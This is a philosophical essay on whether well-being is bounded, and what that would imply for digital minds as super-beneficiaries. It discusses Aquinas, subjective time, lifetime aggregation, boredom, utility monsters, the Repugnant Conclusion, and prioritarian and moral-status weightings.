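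Aquinas distinguishes the good that makes people happy from their enjoyment of it. The good is God, and no good could be greater, so in this respect no one's happiness can exceed anyone else's. But some people are happier because they are better disposed to enjoy God. Aquinas also agrees with Augustine that someone who knows God and other things as well is no happier for knowing the other things, because no finite good can add anything to an infinite one.

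All the blessed therefore have their desires completely satisfied, yet some are happier than others, just as two cups can both be full while one holds more. If this is coherent, it is a mistake to infer that nobody could be better off than a person who wants nothing more. Proportionalists about desires make this inference, and so does Epicurus when he claims to be as happy as Zeus.

Aquinas's notion of happiness is narrower than well-being in one respect, since perfect happiness is impossible in this life, while people on earth can fare well or badly. But he compares how well things go for different people, which makes his view easier to compare with modern ones than the Stoics' is. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he says that some of the blessed enjoy God more because they have more charity, by which he means love of God. More charity brings more desire, which makes a person readier to receive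 what they desire. He also says that charity can increase in this life without any fixed limit. God's own happiness is the upper bound on this view, since no creature can know God as fully as God does. Below that bound, a creature that loved God more would be happier, however content the others already were.

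## Limits at a moment and totals over a lifetime

Epicurus, the Stoics and Plotinus all denied that a happy life becomes better by lasting longer. Most people disagree, and if they are right, a limit on how well things can go at a moment may not limit whole lives. Suppose nobody can have more than 1 unit of well-being per subjective year. A human who averages 0.7 for 80 years has a total of 56. A digital mind that runs at human speed and spends the same 80 years at the maximum has 80, about 1.4 times as much. But if it runs a thousand times as fast, it may live through 80,000 subjective years and have a total of 80,000, more than 1,400 times the human's.

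The larger figure depends on the assumptions that we should measure the digital mind's life by its own time rather than by the calendar, and that the well-being of a whole life is the sum of the well-being of its years. A sceptic about vastly better digital lives could reject either assumption.

### Subjective time and clock time

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first assumption, citing a 2014 paper by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They point out that computers run through their steps millions of times as fast as human neurons fire, so digital minds could probably think at least thousands of times as fast as we do. If such a mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they think subjective time is the right measure of how much it gains from a longer life.

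A thought experiment in Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) shows why many people agree. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole life many times, and some simulations take less than an hour while others take decades. If the simulations are conscious, every copy has exactly the experiences Simone had, and no copy can tell how fast it is running. It seems that all these lives must feel equally good or bad to the people living them, however long they take by the clock.

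Mogensen disagrees. He first distinguishes how long an experience feels from how long someone believes it lasts. A person who is in pain for six minutes, but always believes it was five, is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must be something about the experience itself, and he considers two theories of what that could be.

On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. The theory may explain this report, but it is hard to see why a pain would be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts moved faster during it. Faster thoughts might make the pain more intense, for example by allowing more dread, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense.

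On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. Mogensen asks why it should matter how many frames a pain is divided into. If a mind's experience were continuous, its whole waking day might count as a single frame, and eight hours of pain would then be no worse for it than one second. More frames might be worse if we are unconscious in the gaps between them, because a faster frame rate could fill more of the time with pain. But then the badness would depend on how much clock time the pain fills, and the effect would be limited. If each frame lasts 10 milliseconds and each gap lasts 30, closing all the gaps would make a pain only four times as bad. Closing them could make it a thousand times as bad only if we were unconscious for 99.9% of our waking lives.

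As for Simone, Mogensen thinks that two experiences can be indistinguishable without being equally good or bad. We might call two experiences indistinguishable if we can pair up their moments so that the person having them couldn't tell the paired moments apart. One second of constant pain is then indistinguishable from two seconds of the same pain, since we can pair each moment *t* in the first with 2*t* in the second, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

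This reply may not be enough. When an ordinary brain is in pain for two seconds instead of one, about twice as much happens in it. In Simone's slower copies, the same things happen as in the faster ones, only more slowly. A reader of Mogensen's paper suggests a version without computers, in which two identical brains go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other. Someone could accept that more pain events are worse and still deny that slowing the same events down makes them worse.

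In 2020, the researcher Jason Schukraft gave a 70% probability to the claim that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in a way that matters morally. Mogensen suggests 10–30% in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper, and says that his view isn't very stable.

Measuring by clock time wouldn't give the sceptic a bound on lifetime totals anyway, as the table shows. The human averages 0.7 units a year, and each digital mind has the maximum of 1.

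| | Calendar years | Subjective years | Total by the clock | Total in subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 80 | 56 | 56 |
| Digital mind, 1,000 times as fast | 80 | 80,000 | 80 | 80,000 |
| Digital mind at a thousandth of human speed | 80,000 | 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| Digital mind at human speed | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

If clock time is what counts, the advantage passes from fast minds to slow ones. Engineers could make someone's life a thousand times as good by running it on slow hardware, without giving the person any extra thoughts or feelings. That is at least as odd as anything that follows from counting subjective time. One of the summary's readers points out that lowering a processor's clock speed only makes it wait longer between steps, and the waiting may matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. This wouldn't affect the mind in the last row, which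 has over 1,400 times the human's total on either measure because it runs at human speed and lasts longer.

### What counts once and what counts every year

Adding up years is natural for pleasure, which lasts for a certain time and then ends, but less natural for some of the goods on objective lists. Suppose the vet finishes her history, which is entirely accurate, at 60 and lives to 80. If her achievement adds 0.1 to her well-being each year after that, it adds 2 in total. A digital mind that wrote an equally good history and then did nothing for 80,000 years would gain 8,000. It is hard to believe that an equally good book could be worth so much more to its author just because the author lived longer afterwards.

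It seems better to count an achievement once. But then a limit on well-being per year doesn't obviously apply to it, and neither does the dispute about how to measure time. A fast mind that wrote a thousand good histories in 80 calendar years would have a thousand achievements, however we measured the time it took.

Knowledge may be different, since the vet still knows the valley's history in every year after she learns it. Learning something at 20 seems better than learning it on one's deathbed, partly because a young person has time to use and enjoy what they know. It isn't clear that merely continuing to know it adds anything. The case for counting friendship year by year is stronger, because friends have to keep spending time together and caring about each other.

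Desire theorists also have to decide when a satisfied desire benefits someone. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, compares four answers. Suppose the vet wants a footpath along the river, but only between the ages of 40 and 60. The path opens when she is 50 and stays open for a hundred years, and she dies at 80. If a satisfied desire benefits her whenever its object exists, she benefits for a hundred years, seventy of them after her death. If it benefits her whenever she has the desire, she benefits for twenty years, including ten in which there was no path. If it benefits her only when she both wants the path and has it, she benefits for ten years. Forrester calls this third answer "concurrentism" and defends it. (On his remaining option, the benefit starts once she has had both the desire and the path, and continues until both have gone. In this case it gives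 a hundred years again.)

The choice matters for lifetime totals. If the object's existence were enough, anyone who had ever wanted 396 + 575 to equal 971 would benefit forever, because the sum will always be true. Every human could then have an unlimited total without doing anything. Forrester rejects this answer partly because people can't benefit at times when they don't exist. He also thinks the benefit of a satisfied desire at a given time should depend on how strongly the person wants the thing then. If he wanted to be an astronaut as a child but no longer does, becoming one now wouldn't benefit him.

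Concurrentism gives more sensible results for humans, but it doesn't limit how much well-being a longer life can contain. Shulman and Bostrom's mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars would benefit for as long as it existed and kept that desire. If the desire had strength 1, the mind would gain 80 units in 80 years and 80,000 in 80,000 years. Forrester adds that people benefit from a satisfied desire only while they are aware that it is satisfied. This condition rules out benefits to unconscious minds and might limit how many satisfied desires can benefit someone at once, but the benefits can still continue year after year.

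### Whether a good life is the sum of its moments

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a life is not the sum of the well-being at each of its moments. He appeals to the common view that a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. He suspects that people hold this view because they care how the events of a life fit together as a story. For example, a politician who wins office after years of failure has made those years worthwhile. If he wins the lottery and retires instead, he may be just as well off from day to day, but his earlier efforts were wasted.

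He also argues that if lifetime well-being were a sum, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest total a person could end up with, and an unhappy one would lower the highest. We don't think that a person's early years limit how good their life can turn out to be.

Velleman compares moments of well-being to other things whose values we can't simply add. A second egg roll may be worth less to you than the first because you already have one. When we judge how well someone is doing at a given moment, we ignore how that moment affects the value of earlier and later ones, so we shouldn't expect these judgements to add up to the value of the whole life.

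Hersch and Weltman (2022) instead defend "well-being atomism", the view that the value of a life depends solely on the value of each of its moments. A book chapter also called *Well-Being and Time* argues that we should add up the good in a life and subtract the bad, and that the story of a life matters only when it affects the person's experience. For example, the politician's pride in his victory could make his later years happier than the lottery winner's. Velleman stipulates that his cases contain no such differences, but we may find it hard to ignore them when we judge the cases.

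Even if Velleman is right, it isn't clear that his view helps the sceptic. It does allow that more good years may not make a life better. He compares deciding when to die with deciding how to end a story, and thinks a person may reasonably accept death even though they could have had a few more good weeks. The sceptic could add that making a story a thousand times longer doesn't make it a thousand times better, so a digital life of 80,000 years might be no better as a story than a good human life. But Velleman doesn't claim any limit to how good a life's story can be. He also thinks people have an interest in being well off at each moment, which their interest in a good life as a whole doesn't override. So someone whose life story is already good might still benefit from many thousands more good years.

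If the value of a life isn't determined by how well it goes at each moment, a limit on momentary well-being may matter less than the sceptic supposes. Two lives of the same length could have the same well-being at every moment, and one could still be much better because of how its parts fit together.

Velleman thinks some minds have no lifetime total of well-being. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, so it can't care about having one sequence of good moments instead of another. He concludes that a cow can fare well or badly at a moment but has no total over its life. On this view, the same would be true of a digital mind with no idea of its own past or future, even if it ran for 80,000 years. This is hard to accept for pain. A cow that suffers for a month seems to have fared worse than one that suffers for a minute, whether or not it can think about the month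 as a whole.

Someone who thinks that only the moments matter could also average them instead of adding them up. Lifetime well-being then can't exceed 1, and the human at 0.7 is fairly close to the maximum, however long digital minds live. Proportionalists about desires could get a similar bound by taking the share of a person's desires that are satisfied over their whole life. But averaging makes it too easy for extra years to harm people. If someone has 40 years at 0.9 and then another 40 at 0.7, their average falls to 0.8, so on this view their life would have been better if they had died at 40, even though the later years were as good as the human's in the example.

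### If later years count for less

The sceptic could keep the sum but claim that each further year counts for slightly less. Suppose every year is at the maximum of 1, but each counts 1% less than the year before. The total after *N* years is

100 × (1 − 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>)

Eighty years then give a total of about 55, and an endless life gives 100. A human who averages 0.7 reaches a total of about 39 after 80 years, so the best possible life would be only about 2.6 times as good as theirs.

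The total depends heavily on the rate of decline. If each year counts 0.1% less than the one before, an endless life has a total of 1,000, about 19 times as much as the human's. But if each year counts 1% less, the eightieth year counts for less than half as much as the first, and the thousandth year counts for about as much as the first 23 minutes of life.

If the decline applies to bad things too, a year of torture at that age would be no worse than 23 minutes of it at the beginning of life. If the sceptic says instead that only good things count for less, a good life could become worse than no life merely by continuing in the same way, which would be strange. Suppose each year contains 1 unit of good and a tenth of a unit of bad. The total good never reaches 100, but the total bad reaches 100 after a thousand years, so the bad would then outweigh the good.

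Time alone doesn't seem to reduce a good's value. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman denies that any period of life has less value than another in itself. He discusses Michael Slote, who even thinks that what happens late in life naturally counts for more. Velleman replies that a politician choosing between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties, knowing nothing else about his life, would probably be indifferent. If so, the sceptic needs to point to something that happens in a long life to make its later years worth less.

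### Boredom and the Makropulos case

Bernard Williams thought boredom would eventually spoil any endless human life. His example comes from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century, is 342 and has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. Williams argued that someone who lived for ever would either keep the same character and run out of things that mattered to them, or change so much that they had no reason to look forward to the life of the person they would become.

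The boredom Williams describes would presumably take a long time to arrive. If Makropulos had 300 good years before she lost interest, she had nearly four 80-year lifetimes. So even if Williams is right, the limit on a person's lifetime well-being could be several times the total that people reach now. His argument is also about beings like us, and a mind with wider interests or greater abilities might take much longer to run out of things to do.

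The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures are not worth repeating. For example, someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can may have no reason to climb it again. But people keep enjoying good meals, music and the company of friends throughout their lives, as long as they leave enough time in between. Fischer saw no reason why this enjoyment should ever end.

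Another reply is that some of the desires that give us reason to live may never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, a task it is hard to imagine her ever finishing. If she did finish physics, she could turn to mathematics, where discoveries needn't run out. The sceptic would have to say that the value of her discoveries shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite.

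Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved all practical problems, distinguishes feeling bored from having nothing left that is worth being interested in. Perhaps the most important discoveries come early. Small children learn that objects continue to exist when nobody sees them and that other people have minds, and few adults ever discover anything as fundamental. But we don't think life gets steadily worse after age four. This suggests that new fundamental discoveries are only a small part of what makes a life good, so a shortage of them wouldn't make later years worth almost nothing.

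If later years are worth less only because people get bored, they needn't be worth less for the digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom imagine, which never tire of their pleasures. Boredom also varies between people, so one person might tire of life after 200 years while another still enjoys gardening after 2,000. Engineers could choose to build minds like the gardener's.

The sceptic can reply that boredom is sometimes a correct response. Someone who has seen a film a hundred times may be bored because they have already got everything worthwhile out of it. If so, removing their boredom would only stop them from noticing that another viewing has little to offer.

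A mind that lived through the same wonderful day for 80,000 years and forgot it every night would never be bored, so any limit on the value of its life would have to come from something other than boredom. A hedonist who adds up pleasure must say that this life is a thousand times as good as an 80-year version. Many people would doubt this, especially if they think that knowledge, achievement and friendship matter too, since the mind never learns anything new, finishes anything or gets to know anyone better. But their objection is to repetition, so it doesn't apply to a mind whose days continue to differ in ways that matter. To show that the value of every long life is limited, they would have to show that any mind, whatever its abilities, eventually runs out of such differences.

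## What a limit on each life would leave open: cost, numbers and misery

Even if every mind eventually ran out of new things worth doing, so that no life could be much better than a good human one, digital minds could still be super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries by how efficiently they turn resources into well-being, not by how well off they are.

Suppose well-being can't exceed 1 and a flourishing human is at 0.8. If a digital mind is also at 0.8 but costs a hundredth as much to run, the resources that support the human could support a hundred such minds, with a total well-being of 80. Raising the human to the upper bound would add only 0.2. The digital minds' total could exceed the human's well-being even if each of them were much worse off than the human. A hundred minds at 0.1 would have a total of 10, which is 12.5 times the human's well-being.

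### Cheap lives and fast copying

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be cheap because computer hardware keeps getting cheaper and virtual goods usually cost less than the houses and vehicles that humans need. Digital minds also needn't age, fall ill or put up with bad weather. Mathers complains in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that Shulman and Bostrom cite no evidence about the cost of running such a mind. The complaint is fair, but an upper bound on well-being doesn't help settle that cost, which depends on engineering and prices.

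Digital minds could also multiply very quickly. If one mind copied itself once a month and every copy did the same, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 months, given enough hardware. Mathers objects that large numbers are not the same as efficiency. If each digital mind used as many resources as a human, a trillion of them would have more well-being than all of humanity, but no more per unit of resources. He is right about the definition, but copying can also make minds more efficient, because it saves the resources needed to raise them. A copy of an adult mind is an adult from the start, whereas a human takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up.

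Numbers and low costs matter most when digital minds and humans need the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income. If digital minds had an equal claim to it and multiplied fast enough, equal payments would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the money instead went wherever it did the most good, it might pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's. Mathers replies that many countries pay disabled people extra because their needs are greater, and few people think this unfair. Humans could similarly receive more because they cost more to support. Unequal payments therefore needn't be unjust, but the extra money for humans would still buy less well-being than it could elsewhere.

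An upper bound might make sharing easier, though. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans kept 0.01% of all resources and super-beneficiaries had the rest, this might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because there would be so much wealth. Mathers finds the reasoning unclear. He also notes Bostrom's suggestion elsewhere that future humans might discover expensive ways to reach very high well-being. If well-being is bounded at 1 and a small share of the wealth takes a person to 0.9, no such discovery could make that person's life more than about 1.1 times as good at any moment, but more wealth might still buy them more time. So Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would look better if the sceptic were right about the bound.

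### A crowd in place of a monster

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that Nozick's utility monster would have to be about as far above us as we are above barely conscious oysters to make up for leaving billions of people on starvation rations. He then describes "another Utility Monster", the enormous population of the Repugnant Conclusion, whose members have lives barely worth living but together have more well-being than ten billion people with excellent lives.

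A bound on well-being near the human level rules out Nozick's utility monster, but it still allows a huge population with lives barely worth living to have more total well-being than a smaller, better-off one, as in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the bound is 1 and ten billion people are each at 0.8, for a total of 8 billion. More than 800 billion people at 0.01 would have a higher total.

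Most people think the crowd would be the worse outcome. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, imagines that its members have nothing but muzak and potatoes. But digital minds needn't live like that. If 800 billion of them were at 0.8, they would have 80 times the total well-being of the ten billion people, and none of them would be worse off than those people are. So one can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that a vast number of flourishing digital minds would be far better than a much smaller number of flourishing humans.

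The sceptic can deny this only by putting a limit on the value of numbers. Parfit considers a view on which each extra life adds less to the value of a world than the one before, and the total can never exceed a certain limit. He thinks most people who accept such a view would say the world's present population has already practically reached the limit. A billion more flourishing minds would then make the world hardly any better. Each would still be as well off as if it had been the first, so the view limits how good a world can be without limiting anyone's well-being.

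### How badly a life can go

An upper bound on well-being doesn't stop lives from being extremely bad. Chappell finds it plausible that there is a cap on how well off one being can be, and he uses it to explain our reaction to Nozick's utility monster. On his account, when we try to picture the monster, we actually picture a being that becomes only a bit happier by consuming everyone else. We rightly think this would be a terrible outcome, even in terms of total well-being.

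Giving the monster a longer life doesn't solve the problem, according to Chappell. It would seem irrational to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred years or immediate death, so the second fifty years seem worth less than the first. He suggests this is because a normal lifespan is long enough for our most important projects. But we may refuse the gamble partly because we dislike risk.

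Chappell then imagines a "Negative Utility Monster", which can't die and suffers immensely at every moment. Suppose we have some resources that belong to nobody, and whatever would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. Utilitarians would give everything to the monster, and Chappell thinks they are probably right. He admits it is much less obvious that we should give up our own possessions, or even our lives, to help it. Still, the case of unowned resources suggests that one being's interests can outweigh everyone else's, without requiring anyone to be better off than a happy human.

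The example works only if there is no limit to how bad suffering can be within a single life. Chappell cites Parfit for this, but Parfit was discussing suffering spread over many people. In one of Parfit's imagined hells, ten people suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. The second is surely much worse, so an extra victim's suffering matters no less when many others are already suffering. Similarly, a year of agony seems just as bad for someone who has already suffered for a thousand years as for someone who hasn't.

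Anything that makes happy digital minds cheap to run and copy could do the same for miserable ones. For this reason, Shulman and Bostrom want measures against the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue", even if they leave humans somewhat worse off. An upper bound makes such misery harder to outweigh. If no mind's well-being can exceed 1, balancing one mind at −1,000 takes at least a thousand happy minds, assuming happiness can balance misery at all.

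It is also risky to limit the total value of happiness but not the total badness of suffering, because Parfit shows that this combination implies what he calls the Ridiculous Conclusion. Suppose one population has ten billion people who live, on average, about as well as people do now, and another is far larger, with lives that are all much better but include some intense suffering. Once the total value of happiness has reached its limit, each extra life adds to the badness of suffering without adding to the value of happiness. If the second population is large enough, the theory implies that it is worse than the first, even though everyone in it is much better off and glad to be alive.

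Some theories of well-being do have a lower bound. The table shows what each implies about well-being at a moment.

| Theory or measure | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | None obvious | None obvious |
| Totalism about desires, if aversions count against a person | None | None |
| Differentialism | None | None |
| Proportionalism, as satisfied share minus frustrated share | 1 | −1 |
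| Zero-one rule | 1 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | None |
| Objective-list theories | Depends on the goods and how they combine | None obvious, if pain counts as a bad |
| Perfectionism, as the share of one's nature fulfilled | 100% | 0% |

The lower bounds are hard to accept. If nobody ever presses the red button, the mind whose only desire is that someone press it has a proportionalist score of −1, so nobody could be worse off, not even a person under torture. Perfectionism has a similar problem, because a torture victim may have developed most of their capacities and so be far above 0%.

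This also counts against the upper bounds. Proportionalism, the zero-one rule and this version of perfectionism have both upper and lower bounds because they measure well-being as a position between two fixed ends. If that measure is wrong for misery, it may be wrong for happiness too. The sceptic could measure good things as a share and bad things as an amount, but would then have to explain why we should treat them differently.

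### The moral importance of one being's well-being

How well off a being is doesn't settle how much its well-being matters morally. Prioritarians, for example, think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Chappell offers this as another explanation of our reactions to the two monsters, since Nozick's is already doing well and the negative one is doing terribly. But prioritarians may give the negative monster too much weight. Chappell mentions Pummer's "Priority Monster" problem, in which someone is so badly off that the slightest relief for them could justify great harm to everyone else.

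In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa uses prioritarianism to limit the importance of a single happy being. He wants to avoid the conclusion that, for any population, there is a better one that consists of just one individual. Even a hundred billion people with excellent lives would be worse than a single being that was well off enough. Harm and inequality can't explain what is wrong with this conclusion, because it compares two possible worlds, and in one of them only that being ever exists, so nobody loses anything.

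If the best population is the one with the highest total well-being, an upper bound changes this case a great deal. With a bound of 1, two people at 0.8 have a total of 1.6, which no single being can match. Stroppa says a bound also prevents the conclusion on the average view, which ranks populations by average well-being, but this is true only if the bound is a maximum that everyone in some population could reach. If lives can approach 1 but never reach it, every population has an average below 1, and a single being could always be slightly above that average. Even if 1 is a maximum, the average view implies that one being at 0.95 is better than a billion people at 0.9.

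Stroppa isn't convinced that well-being is bounded, so he limits its moral importance instead. On his "asymptotic prioritarianism", greater well-being always matters more, but its importance never exceeds a certain limit. Suppose, for example, that a life with well-being *w* has an importance of *w*/(1 + *w*), at least if it is worth living. A person at 9 then has an importance of 0.9, and a monster at a million has just under 1. Together, two people at 9 therefore matter more than any single monster, even though the monster is vastly better off.

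A drawback of this view is that no benefit to a being at 9, however large, could matter as much as raising someone from 1 to 2. Raising that person adds about 0.17 to the total importance, while benefits to the being at 9 can never add more than 0.1. Stroppa replies that other prioritarians already accept something similar. If importance is the square root of well-being, giving 1 unit to someone at 0 matters more than giving 1,000 units to someone at a million. But on that view giving 3,000 units would matter more, whereas on Stroppa's view there may be no gift large enough. He thinks this is worth accepting to avoid the Monstrous Conclusion. Someone who already believes in a bound near the human level has less reason to accept it, at least if they add up well-being.

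A limit on how much each being matters doesn't limit how much many beings matter together. If we add up importance across beings, Stroppa's view even favours large numbers of modest lives, because two lives with a well-being of 1 (which count for 0.5 each) matter more than one with a well-being of 99. Without the priority adjustment, it would take a hundred lives at 1 to outweigh the one at 99. Stroppa therefore prefers to combine his view with others, such as those on which a life has to be better than some threshold to make the world better. But if a billion cheap digital minds had flourishing lives, each of those lives would be above any reasonable threshold.

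On Shelly Kagan's view, one being could instead matter far more than its well-being alone would imply. Kagan thinks people's interests carry more weight than animals' interests, as Sebo (2019) explains in a review of Kagan's book on animals. One of his formulas multiplies a being's level of well-being by its degree of moral status. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* calls the result "status-adjusted welfare". If a digital mind had ten times our moral status and was at 0.8, its status-adjusted welfare would be 8, although it was no better off than a human at 0.8. If it was at −0.8, its misery would count ten times as much as that of a human at the same level.

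Many people reject this multiplier. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Kagan's book, says the opposing view is common but usually unstated. On that view, the same interests count equally whoever has them. The essay also rejects two of Kagan's central premises. Others accept that humans matter more than animals but claim we have "full" moral status, which no being could exceed. Kagan thinks a being could have higher status than ours, because it could have greater psychological capacities of the kind that give us our status.

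Kagan's multiplier might appeal to perfectionists who measure well-being as the share of a being's nature that it has fulfilled. They could say that a thriving oyster is as well off as a thriving human but matters far less, which would make the shared upper bound easier to accept. But if our greater capacities make us matter more than an oyster, a digital mind with much greater capacities than ours might matter more than we do, even though it would be no better off.
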